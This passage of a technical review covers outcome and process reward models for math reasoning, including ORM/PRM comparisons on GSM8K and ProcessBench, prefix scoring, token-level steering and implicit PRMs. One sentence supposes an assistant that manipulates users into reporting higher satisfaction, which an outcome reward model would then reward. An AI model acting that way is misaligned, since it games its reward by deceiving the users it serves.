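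The ORM's training gave every solution with the right answer the same label. An ORM that had learned only to recognize right answers would not tend to score sound solutions above flawed ones that reached the right answer, so the share of flawed solutions among right answers should stay roughly the same. A general tendency to give low scores would not change that share either, because only the order of the scores matters at this stage.

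For each system, two raters checked solutions to 200 problems that the system had answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of these solutions with at least one wrong step. The main figure is the average of the two raters' percentages.

| How the solving model was trained | How the solution was chosen | Flawed (%) | Both raters found a flaw (%) | At least one rater did (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
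| Human-written solutions | majority voting | 11.4 | 4.8 | 18.0 |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 4.4 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 3.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Own solutions that passed an answer check | majority voting | 19.8 | 7.9 | 31.7 |
| Own solutions that passed an answer check | ORM | 12.4 | 2.1 | 22.8 |
| Own solutions that the ORM scored highest | ORM | 5.5 | 2.6 | 8.4 |

For the solver trained on human-written solutions, choosing solutions with the ORM cut the flawed share from 11.4% to 4.4%, or from about 23 in 200 to about 9. Choosing with the PRM cut it to 3.5%, only about two fewer flawed solutions in 200 than with the ORM.

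The last two columns show that the result depends heavily on what counts as a flaw; they are not confidence intervals. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. It was 0.915 when annotators looked for the first mistake in the training solutions. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to how subtle the mistakes are in solutions that reach the correct answer.

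The team's examples show how varied these flaws are. In one, a shop has sold 65 crates of bread against a target of 120. The solution wrongly totals the sales as 55 and subtracts to get 65. It then treats 65 as the number sold and subtracts again, which gives the right shortfall of 55. In another, the arithmetic is correct but the text says "there are 2 days in a day". One rater objected to a blank line before the answer in a solution the team considers correct.

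The ORM lowers the share by either count, although the ranges are wide and overlap. For the solver trained on human-written solutions, the share falls from 4.8% to 0.6% if both raters must find a flaw, and from 18.0% to 8.3% if one is enough. Both counts also fall for the solver trained with answer checks. This is good evidence that the ORM's scores reflect the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer.

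It is weaker evidence that the ORM can find the wrong step. The ORM could pick a clean solution from dozens with the same answer by favoring short, conventional ones, which have fewer places to go wrong. In preliminary experiments, the team also used the verifiers to choose each next step from 96 candidates, rather than a finished solution. Final-answer error rose by about 3% with the ORM and 1% with the PRM. After a manual check, the team attributed most of the problem to the solving model, which often made the same mistake in all 96 candidates. That doesn't obviously explain why the ORM did worse than the PRM.

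### Training against the ORM

The last two rows of the table compare two ways of training a solving model without human step labels. Both start from the underlying model with five worked examples in its prompt. In each round, the model writes 96 solutions per problem and trains on some of them. One method keeps every solution with the right answer, while the other keeps only the solution that the ORM scores highest. In both cases, the ORM chooses the final solution at test time.

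Training against the ORM lowered the flawed share from 12.4% to 5.5% and the final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8%. The ORM worked better than the answer check itself, even though it only imperfectly predicts that check. Uesato and colleagues explain this by their earlier finding that the ORM agreed with step labels. If the ORM has in effect learned to judge steps, the solving model gets something like step feedback without anyone labelling a step.

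The two raters' verdicts make this result much less secure than the one for choosing solutions. The share of solutions in which at least one rater found a flaw falls from 22.8% to 8.4%, but the share in which both did rises slightly, from 2.1% to 2.6%, an increase of about one solution in 200. The whole improvement is therefore in flaws that only one rater saw. These may well be real, since such mistakes can be subtle, or they may be matters of wording and layout that the ORM happened to discourage.

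The two versions differ in how strictly they filter solutions, as well as in the source of the reward. Keeping the best of 96 solutions is a stricter filter than keeping every one with the right answer, whatever the ORM has learned. The ORM's advantage also nearly disappears if the solving model first trains on human-written solutions. Further training then gives a flawed share of 3.7% with the answer check (0.5% to 6.9%, depending on whether both raters must find a flaw), 3.4% with the ORM (0.0% to 6.8%) and 3.8% with the PRM (0.5% to 7.1%). A model that has already learned to write conventional solutions seems to gain little more from the ORM in this respect.

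### When a wrong step no longer means a wrong answer

Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing from their agreement result and name two conditions it may depend on. One is that computing the answer is much harder for the verifier without the written reasoning than with it. That was plausible for their model on GSM8K but is less certain for recent models, some of which solve these problems so easily that a verifier built on them might recognize the right answer without relying much on the steps.

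The other condition is that wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Suppose that a fraction a of the sampled solutions reach the right answer, and a fraction q of those contain a wrong step. Since every solution with a wrong answer contains one too,

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{wrong step}) = \frac{aq}{aq + (1-a)}.$$

The DeepMind solver got about 59% of problems right on a single attempt, and 11.4% of the right answers chosen by majority voting had flawed steps. If every wrong answer also has a flawed step, these figures imply that roughly 14% of solutions with a flawed step still reach the right answer. So if an ORM detects a wrong step and has no other information about the solution, its best prediction is "incorrect", which is also the step label.

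The best prediction changes to "correct" once that probability passes one half, which happens when a exceeds 1/(1 + q). If q is 3.5%, the rate that Zheng and colleagues found on GSM8K, training on outcome labels would reward accepting flawed solutions only if the solver were right more than 96.6% of the time. If q is 51.8%, the rate they found on Omni-MATH, that threshold falls to about 66%.

A better solver can thus make outcome labels less informative about steps, unless its reasoning improves along with its answers. The calculation treats all wrong steps alike, whereas a real ORM could learn that some kinds of mistake are more likely to lead to a wrong answer. But its scores would then agree less with the step labels, which mark every kind of mistake as wrong. This may help explain why ORMs have since done much worse than the best PRMs on ProcessBench.

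Not every set of hard problems has a rate as high as Omni-MATH's. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) compared solutions with a list of the reasoning steps each problem requires, and only 66 of 996 solutions with right answers (6.6%) scored low for reasoning. But this measure differs from ProcessBench's, because a solution can cover most of the required steps and still contain a mistake that ProcessBench would count as a flaw.

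The type of mistake matters as much as the rate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classified the errors in 24 pieces of reasoning that ended in a right answer, including some on physics questions. Eight were in lines of thought that the model was only exploring or later repaired. Seven were in supplementary claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two undermined the argument for the answer.

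The sample is small, but it suggests why outcome labels may teach an ORM little about such errors. A mistake in a side remark hardly changes the chance of a right answer, so an ORM that estimates that chance well should barely lower its score, while a PRM trained to predict whether the steps so far are correct should lower its score sharply. On GSM8K, most mistakes lead to a wrong answer, so the two verifiers can give similar scores.

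Uesato and colleagues expect outcome and step feedback to diverge further outside mathematics, where bad behavior may improve the outcome. Their example is an assistant that manipulates users into reporting higher satisfaction. An ORM trained on those reports would learn to score the manipulative step highly.

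## Ordinary outcome models asked to score unfinished work

Uesato and colleagues trained the ORM in the DeepMind study to predict the outcome after every step, so its training included unfinished solutions. Many outcome models are trained only on complete responses, so a solution that stops at line 3 differs from their training data. Researchers still use these models to score partial responses, both to look for errors in mathematics and to steer chat models as they write. The resulting scores carry some information, but they are much less dependable than the same models' scores for finished work.

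### Why a prefix is unfamiliar

Cobbe and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every token its solution's label, and *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses the same method. The best prediction at a given prefix is the fraction of training solutions starting with it that end in the right answer. This fraction is the prefix's value for the model that wrote the solutions.

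If the loss includes only scores for complete solutions, training does not push the model to score prefixes accurately. Its score for lines 1 to 3 of the algebra problem is then a by-product of what it learned about finished solutions. Those lines are correct, but they would be useless as a final response because they never state the numerator. A low score would therefore be right for the three lines as a complete answer but wrong as a measure of whether line 3 is correct.

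### A large outcome model on ProcessBench

Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B is the ORM that nearly matched the Qwen team's 72B PRM at picking answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, describe how they trained it on 618,000 English and Chinese problems, each with six complete solutions. They wanted it to give feedback on intermediate steps, but they labelled the solutions only by checking final answers. If k of the six solutions to problem x are right, the loss is

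$$-\frac{1}{k(6-k)}\sum_{\text{right, wrong}}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{right}})-r(x,y_{\text{wrong}})\big),$$

where r is the model's score, σ is the logistic function and the sum runs over all pairs of a right and a wrong solution. The model thus learns to rank solutions to the same problem.

To test it on steps, Zhang and colleagues cut each ProcessBench solution of N steps into N prefixes and had the ORM score each one separately. Its average F1 was 38.9. That is higher than seven of the eleven PRMs in the comparison, though those seven have at most 8 billion parameters. It is also only half the 78.3 of the 72B PRM. The separate accuracies show what went wrong:

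| | ORM: errors found (%) | ORM: correct solutions passed (%) | PRM: errors found (%) | PRM: correct solutions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.1 | 46.1 | 78.7 | 97.9 |
| MATH | 39.7 | 58.1 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.1 | 56.6 | 67.9 | 82.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 18.8 | 50.2 | 64.8 | 78.8 |

The ORM misses many errors but, more strikingly, it rejects more than half of the correct solutions to GSM8K school word problems in ProcessBench. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps, so if false alarms were independent across steps, the ORM would wrongly flag about 14% of sound steps, compared with about 0.4% for the PRM.

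False alarms also lower the scores in the other column, because flagging a sound step before the error earns no credit. Suppose two sound steps come before the first error. At a 14% false-alarm rate, the ORM would reach the error without flagging anything only 74% of the time. To find 41.1% of errors overall, it would have to flag the wrong step in about 56% of those cases. A verifier that flagged steps at random at the same rate would find only about 10% of errors. So the ORM clearly responds to mistakes, but it also gives low scores to many sound prefixes.

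### Where to put the cut-off

A threshold that was too strict would also produce false alarms, but this is an unlikely explanation for GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues followed Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench method, which chooses the threshold for raw scores that gives the highest F1 on GSM8K. If they tuned the ORM's threshold this way, no other single threshold would have raised its F1 there above 43.5. A more lenient one would have passed more correct solutions but missed too many errors to improve F1.

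Having to use a single threshold puts this ORM at a disadvantage because its loss depends only on differences between scores for the same problem. Adding 10 to every score for one problem would not change the loss. Suppose that right and wrong solutions score 5 and 3 on one problem, and 1 and −1 on another. The ORM ranks the solutions to each problem correctly, but a threshold of 2 accepts every solution to the first problem and rejects every solution to the second.

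Doing well on ProcessBench thus requires both a common scale and sensible scores for prefixes, and the ORM's training provided neither. The published results can't show which deficiency hurt its performance more. One could find out by applying a single threshold to the ORM's scores for complete solutions and checking how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. If it separated them reliably, the ORM's poor performance would be due mainly to its prefix scores.

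Another method, used in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), judges each step by how much the score changes from the end of the previous step. Any constant added to all scores for a problem then cancels out. But taking differences can't help if the prefix scores are erratic. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) plots an ORM's step scores for two solutions from the Math-Shepherd data and finds that they are volatile and poorly aligned with which steps are correct. The paper uses these two solutions to illustrate the advantages of a rival method, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

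### Steering a chat model one token at a time

Chat models raise the same problem, with human preference in place of a right answer. A preference model learns from pairs of complete replies to the same prompt, one of which people liked better. Its usual loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

This is the Qwen ORM's loss for a single pair. The two models differ only in whether people or an answer check decides which response should score higher.

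Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used such a model to steer a chat model without retraining it. At each point in a reply, the chat model proposes its ten likeliest next tokens. The preference model scores the text so far with each of them added. The method then picks the token v with the highest value of

$$\text{LM}(v \mid \text{text so far}) + w\,r(\text{text so far} + v),$$

where LM is the chat model's own score for the token and w sets how much the preference model counts. Every call to the preference model except perhaps the last is on an unfinished reply.

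They tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. Steering raised the average reward by 19.56% compared with no steering, but the same reward model both steered the replies and scored them. In a more independent test on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the steered reply at least as good as the unsteered one 64.33% of the time.

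As w increased, the average reward rose and then fell. Prefix scores evidently had some value, but if they predicted the final score well, giving them more weight should not have lowered it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favors short-term reward at the expense of the reply as a whole.

The approach is still current. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the general form of token-level guidance with essentially the same formula, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses ARGS as a baseline.

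### What full replies leave open

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a preference model trained only on full replies may give prefixes any score. The proof treats a reply's score as the sum of its tokens' rewards. Training constrains this sum but not how it is divided among the tokens. If a three-token reply should score 6, the rewards could be 0, 0 and 6, or 2, 2 and 2, or 9, 0 and −3. The score after two tokens would be 0, 4 or 9. In the first case, using the score to steer generation has no effect until the last token.

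The theorem shows what training permits, which may be far from what happens. A real network uses the same weights for prefixes and full replies, so its prefix scores are extrapolations and need not be arbitrary. To see how bad they are in practice, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and cut a quarter of the pairs to each of four lengths. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair, and the preference model's scores gave a second ranking:

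| Share of the summary shown | Model agrees with people |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model appears useful only on complete summaries. But each row covers only about ten pairs, fewer once ties are removed, and people may also find it hard to judge a quarter of a summary.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports the opposite for a similar kind of preference model. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the score after the first block of tokens had a correlation of 0.51 with the final score, and by the third block the correlation was 0.97. Arbitrary scores would not correlate like this, but some of the correlation may come from differences between prompts. Steering requires the model to tell which of two openings for a reply to the same prompt is better. Its early and late scores could agree across prompts without that ability, for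 example if it scores every reply to an easy prompt highly.

### Two conditions for prefix scores

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose two conditions for prefix scores. The first, score consistency, requires that if one full reply scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other reply's prefix of the same length. They argue that a model with this property will lead token-by-token search to the reply the model scores highest.

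Taken literally, the condition is both too strict and too lax. Suppose opening A can lead to replies scoring 9 and 3, while opening B leads to one scoring 7. A must score at least as high as B because 9 beats 7, but B must also score at least as high as A because 7 beats 3, so the two openings must tie. The paper's proof fails when the best next token is tied with others. A model that scores every prefix 0 also meets the condition, although it gives no guidance. The condition makes more sense as a tendency for openings that usually lead to better replies to score higher.

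The measurements follow this looser reading. Xie and colleagues found that on HH-RLHF, the prefix of the preferred reply scored higher than the prefix of the rejected one 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. They compare these figures with an ideal of 100%, but no preference model ranks every complete pair correctly. The one that Khanov and colleagues trained on this dataset ranked 74.58% correctly. Much of the shortfall at 50 tokens may therefore be error that also occurs on complete replies, and some of the rest is unavoidable because the difference that decides the preference has not yet appeared.

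The second condition, preference consistency, is that prefix scores should match how people would judge the prefix. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 made these judgements in place of people, and preference models agreed with them more than 65% of the time at every prefix length. The preference models therefore matched judgements of the prefix more often than they matched the eventual winner. As with the DeepMind ORM, a simple explanation is that a verifier has no access to the text that follows the prefix.

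The two conditions can conflict. After 5 tokens, the judges preferred the opening of the eventual winner less than 45% of the time, and after 50 tokens, less than 65%. A prefix score can reflect how good the text is so far or how good the finished reply is likely to be, but early in a reply these are nearly unrelated.

### What training on prefixes changes

Both teams try to solve the problem by training on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues cut the two replies in each pair to the same length and give each prefix its full reply's label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that a reply starting with one prefix beats a reply starting with the other. This probability is the preference counterpart of value. Cobbe and colleagues used much the same labeling method for mathematics.

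The next table gives average rewards from a separate preference model on 100 prompts per task. Both steered versions always take the top-scoring token. The last column gives best-of-N results with ten complete replies.

| Task | No steering | Steered, trained on full replies | Steered, trained on prefixes | Best of ten full replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.06 | 2.20 |
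| HH-RLHF dialogue | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0.17 |
| UltraFeedback instructions | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

Prefix training clearly helps with summaries but not at all with dialogue. On UltraFeedback, the gain is about two standard errors. A version that samples tokens does somewhat better on the first two tasks, but its lead over ARGS in dialogue is not statistically significant (p = 0.46). For English-to-German translation, steering with a model trained on full sequences lowered the average quality score from 31.7 to 29.4, while steering with one trained on prefixes raised it to 33.2. The standard errors are about 3.5, so the order of the three scores is uncertain.

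In all three rows, choosing among finished replies beats steering with a preference model trained on full replies. It takes more compute because the chat model has to write ten replies, but the preference model scores only full replies, as it was trained to do. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) likewise finds that current preference models pick suboptimal continuations of partial text, and it trains a model to give the best next token the highest score.

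Xie and colleagues add a filter to prefix training. They score each pair of prefixes with a larger preference model and drop the pair if the model's ranking contradicts the inherited label. The remaining pairs are weighted by the larger model's confidence. At 50 tokens, the trained model scored the winning reply's prefix above the losing reply's up to 64.7% of the time.

Prefix training improved replies only slightly with token-by-token steering. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 rated ARGS replies better than or equal to unsteered ones 56.3% of the time before prefix training and 57.0% after. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52.7% and 55.3%. With steering in longer chunks, the rates rose more, from 68.0% to 74.3% and from 66.0% to 70.3%.

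Without the filter and weights, the ARGS figures fell to 46.0% and 47.7%, lower than with no prefix training, and some replies degenerated into repetition. Yet this unfiltered version is close to the method that worked for Rashid and colleagues on summaries. The two teams used different preference models and data, so it is unclear why their results differ. Inherited labels are a plausible cause, since the first few tokens of a reply are weak evidence of which reply will win, and a model trained on them may learn mostly noise.

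### From preference back to correctness

A prefix score in mathematics can predict the outcome well but fail to reflect an error that the solver will probably fix. This failure has no close equivalent in chat. A line of algebra is correct or incorrect whatever follows, but a chat opening such as "That depends on" is neither, so a prefix score can measure little besides where the reply is likely to go.

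Steering is also easier than ProcessBench in one respect, because it compares continuations of the same text and adding a constant to every score for that problem doesn't change their ranking. The Qwen ORM might therefore guide a search better than its F1 suggests, but in their search experiment Zhang and colleagues used it only to choose among finished solutions.

Xie and colleagues did steer solutions to GSM8K problems, with a smaller, general-purpose preference model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two Llama models before and after they trained the preference model on prefixes of maths solutions:

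| How the preference model is used | 1B: before | 1B: after | 3B: before | 3B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 54.0 | – | 61.5 | – |
| On each token (ARGS) | 45.5 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 61.0 |
| On each token (beam search) | 54.5 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| On each chunk (beam search) | 57.5 | 61.0 | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Best of 8 finished solutions | 50.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 |
| Best of 16 finished solutions | 63.5 | 65.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

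Before prefix training, ARGS made both models worse at mathematics, by 8.5 and 6.5 points. Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once, also scores every token but does slightly better than no steering, so unfamiliar prefixes can't be the only reason. Part of the cause may be the way ARGS adds the preference score to the chat model's own score.

Prefix training recovers most of the loss, but it also improves best-of-8, by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6 for the larger. Best-of-8 involves no prefixes, so a large part of the benefit probably comes from extra training on mathematics. Training the same preference model on the same solutions without cutting them into prefixes would show how much the prefixes contribute.

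## Outcome labels with a built-in link to steps

Several teams have changed the outcome model or its loss, rather than training it on prefixes, so that fitting one label per solution also produces a score for every step. These methods need neither human annotators nor the repeated continuations used to produce Monte Carlo labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls such verifiers implicit PRMs. In one study, a method of this kind was better at finding errors than PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. But discriminative verifiers that learn only from answer checks still have F1 scores on ProcessBench at least ten points below the 56.5 of the Qwen team's PRM, which was trained on human labels.

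### A reward built from two language models

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of one language model. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed, while training changes the other copy, $\pi_\theta$. The reward for a solution y compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

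where β is a scale factor. Any loss for whole solutions can train this reward. With cross-entropy, σ(r) is the predicted probability that the final answer is right. With direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for learning from preferences, training pushes the reward of a right solution above that of a wrong one to the same problem. The labels and losses are those of an ORM, and only the form of the score is new.

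That form makes the score easy to split. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$r(y) = \sum_i \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}.$$

The sum of the terms for the tokens in line 4 of the algebra solution is a reward for line 4. The sum of all the terms up to the end of line 4 is a running sum, $q_4$. At the end of the solution, the running sum equals the outcome reward. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a token that is half as likely under $\pi_\theta$ as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ contributes 0.05 × log 0.5, or about −0.035.

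The running sum also says something about the future. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ continues the solution from step t, then

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

The quantity $e^{r/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which equals the ratio for the text so far times the ratio for the continuation. Averaged over continuations from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the second ratio is $\sum \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}} = \sum \pi_\theta = 1$, which leaves only the ratio for the text so far. The running sum is therefore a kind of average over the final rewards that the solution could still get. Yuan and colleagues interpret it as a value, and the reward for a step as the change in value that the step causes.

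### What the derivation leaves open

The identity holds for any two language models, including a $\pi_\theta$ that has learned nothing about mathematics, so it is not evidence that the reward reflects whether answers are right, let alone that the step terms reflect where mistakes occur. The running sum estimates value in the usual sense only if the reward is accurate for the continuations that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would write, but the training data contain only eight solutions per problem.

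Rashid and colleagues proved that training an ordinary preference model on full replies does not determine how a reply's score is divided among its tokens. A log-ratio reward removes this freedom, because the rewards of all possible solutions determine $\pi_\theta$, which determines every token's term. However, training covers almost none of the possible solutions, and the rewards of the rest remain undetermined.

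The kind of average matters too. Yuan and colleagues prove that $q_t$ lies between the mean and the maximum of the possible final rewards, which correspond to soft and hard Monte Carlo labels. They suggest that it could avoid the errors of both, but a value between two flawed estimates isn't necessarily accurate. With a small β, $q_t$ can be much closer to the maximum. Suppose one continuation in ten ends with a reward of 0.1 and the other nine with −0.3. The mean is −0.26, but $q_t$ is about −0.015. A wrong step that the reference model repairs only occasionally may therefore lower a solution's score only slightly. As with Monte Carlo labels, even an exact value would not directly measure whether the step is correct.

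### Good at picking answers, weaker on steps

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions to 33,000 problems. They scored each test solution by its lowest step reward and picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The table gives the average over those three sample sizes and the three models that generated the solutions.

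| Verifier | Best-of-N accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO loss | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy loss | 48.4 |
| PRM with Monte Carlo labels, same solutions | 47.8 |
| Probabilities from the reference model alone, no reward training | 45.8 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO loss (another preference loss) | 45.7 |

The Monte Carlo PRM took about 39 times as much compute to develop as the cross-entropy version. Further training on Monte Carlo step labels did not help the DPO version, which averaged 50.1% with that training and 50.4% without it. Yuan and colleagues caution that the cause may be noise in those labels or the way they used them.

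Ranking solutions by the probability an ordinary chat model assigns to their weakest step gives 45.8% (fourth row), so the outcome labels add at most 4.6 points, and nothing with the KTO loss.

Guiding a search tests step scores more directly, and the implicit PRM did badly at it. *Linking Process to Outcome* compares it with an ordinary ORM trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the same data. With 100 samples per problem, search reached 60.7% accuracy on the MATH problems when guided by the ORM and 52.6% when guided by the implicit PRM. The paper promotes a rival method, so its version of the implicit PRM may not be the best possible, but the implicit PRM also did worse than the ORM with two other base models.

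### Looking for a drop in confidence

AutoPSV (2024) uses an ordinary outcome verifier to make step labels. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the first stage trains a verifier to predict the final outcome after every step. The second stage labels each step by how that prediction changes, marking the step as wrong if confidence drops, and trains the verifier further on these labels. If confidence over five steps is 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.02, the fall from 0.85 to 0.10 places the error at step 4.

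Looking for a drop in the verifier's confidence should avoid the false alarms that a fixed threshold raises on hard problems, where confidence is low from the start. But the rule can still mislabel steps because it relies on the verifier. If the verifier predicts that a mistake will be corrected later, its confidence stays high and the wrong step is labeled correct. Confidence can also fall at a correct step that leads into a difficult calculation, so that step is labeled wrong.

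Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, re-ran both methods as baselines for a verifier that writes out its checks. They trained them on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and measured F1 on ProcessBench:

| Method | 3,200 solutions | 197,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM | 26.7 | 41.5 |
| AutoPSV | 28.6 | 45.3 |

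More data helps, but the untrained Qwen3 model scored 63.8 when Fan and colleagues prompted it to check each solution. Much of the knowledge needed to find errors was therefore already in the base model, and neither training method made the step scores reflect it. The prompted model could write out its reasoning first, so this isn't a fair comparison of training methods.

The verifiers again rank differently on the two tests. AutoPSV has the higher F1, but when choosing among eight solutions, it averaged no more than 67.4%, compared with 68.8% for the implicit PRM with the larger training set and 67.8% for majority voting.

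*FreePRM* (2025) starts from cruder labels, giving each step the label of the final answer. Because some of these labels will be wrong, the verifier divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a third option for doubtful labels. It can therefore avoid marking the correct early steps of a failed solution as wrong. However, the loss would also approach zero if the verifier chose the third option every time, so the loss alone does not force it to judge any step.

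### Two sets of scores for EurusPRM

The EurusPRM models, which gave the last step the lowest score more than half the time in the Qwen study, come from an overlapping group of researchers and use the implicit design. Their published F1 scores on ProcessBench differ widely:

| Model and source of the scores | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, Zhang and colleagues | 44.3 | 35.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 31.2 |
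| Stage 1, Fan and colleagues | 54.7 | 41.2 | 24.7 | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| Stage 2, Zhang and colleagues | 47.3 | 35.7 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 31.3 |
| Stage 2, Fan and colleagues | 67.0 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 30.7 | 46.6 |

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* repeats the lower figures from Zhang and colleagues rather than measuring them again. Fan and colleagues do not say where their figures come from or why they are higher.

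If Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold on GSM8K in the usual way, no other single threshold could have raised 47.3 to 67.0 there, so the step scores themselves would have to differ. If they didn't tune it that way, the threshold could well explain the gap, because a log-ratio has no natural cut-off such as 0.5. The published work doesn't establish the cause, but if the step scores do differ, one tester might have used the reward for each step and the other the running sum, for example, or the two might have formatted the solutions differently.

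Fan and colleagues also list Stage 2 as trained partly on labels from a stronger model, so even its higher score cannot be attributed to outcome labels alone.

### Letting the worst prefix carry the label

A log-ratio adds up contributions from every token, whereas one wrong step is enough to make a solution flawed. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* builds this second idea into training. The model predicts the probability $p_t$ that the prefix up to step t contains an error. The true label of the whole solution is the maximum of its prefix labels, and only the solution's label is known. This setup is called multiple-instance learning, and a typical use is finding a tumour in a large tissue image when the only label indicates whether the image contains one.

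The most direct method is to train the largest $p_t$ to match the outcome label. When the team tried this, the PRM quickly turned into an ORM. It gave a meaningful score at the last step and trivial scores at all the others. This happened because the last prefix is the complete solution, so it contains everything the verifier needs to predict the label, and the loss doesn't require good scores for earlier prefixes.

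The solution was to spread the label over all prefixes while giving suspicious ones more weight:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Training fits $\hat p$ to the outcome. A very small α brings back the maximum, and a very large one gives a plain average.

The team proves that for a small enough α, the true prefix labels are the unique optimum. The proof requires a limit on how much more often sound prefixes occur in flawed solutions than in flawless ones. This condition fails for problems the solving model never gets right, because their sound prefixes appear only in failed solutions. Monte Carlo labels also have trouble with these problems. The theorem also assumes that the outcome label records whether any step is wrong, so a right answer reached through flawed steps gives a misleading training signal, as the team acknowledges.

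The main experiments use α = 1, far above the small values in the theorem. Since every $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1, no prefix can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong at step 4 and the verifier scores it perfectly, at 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Then $\hat p$ is only 0.64, compared with 0.99 at α = 0.2, and the loss on this solution would fall if the verifier also raised its scores for the three sound steps. If only the last of twenty prefixes is wrong, $\hat p$ at α = 1 is 0.13. The main thing keeping the scores of sound steps low at α = 1 is that similar steps also appear in correct solutions.

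The team chose this setting because it still worked best among those tested on the MATH part of ProcessBench. This used human step labels, but only to set one number. Raising α improved F1 on the two hardest benchmarks and lowered it on GSM8K, as one would expect if spreading blame makes a verifier find more errors but raise more false alarms.

The next table compares the methods on ProcessBench. The last column uses the procedure from *SCAN* for cleaning Monte Carlo labels.

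| Base model | Implicit PRM | AutoPSV | Weakest-link training | Monte Carlo labels | Cleaned Monte Carlo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 30.9 | – | 37.6 | 21.8 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 32.5 | – | 40.2 | 27.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3, 4B (Fan and colleagues) | 41.5 | 45.3 | – | – | 61.7 |

Weakest-link training has the highest F1 in the first two rows, although it uses only final-answer labels. Comparing rows is risky because the same cleaning procedure gives 29.1 in one study and 61.7 in the other, so the training data and base model can matter more than the method.

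A reward model trained with the weakest-link method also picks answers well. Its accuracy on MATH problems averaged 55.2% across three solving models and samples of 8, 32 and 64 solutions, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on Monte Carlo labels, 50.2% for majority voting and 49.6% for the implicit PRM.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of missing step labels. The team reduced PRM800K's human step labels to one label per solution and trained a Qwen3 model on them with α = 0.2. Its F1 nearly matched that of a PRM trained on all the step labels. So when a solution's label records whether any step is wrong, comparing many solutions can recover much of the information about where the error lies. But these labels came from people who had checked the steps, and checking only the final answers would have passed flawed solutions that reached the right answer.

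### Chaining the step probabilities

The product rule described earlier multiplies a PRM's step scores after training. *Linking Process to Outcome* makes the product part of the training itself. For each step, the verifier predicts $h_t$, the probability that the step puts the solution beyond recovery, given that no earlier step has. The probability of a right answer is then

$$S = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T).$$

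The loss is −log S for a solution with a right answer and −log(1 − S) for one with a wrong answer.

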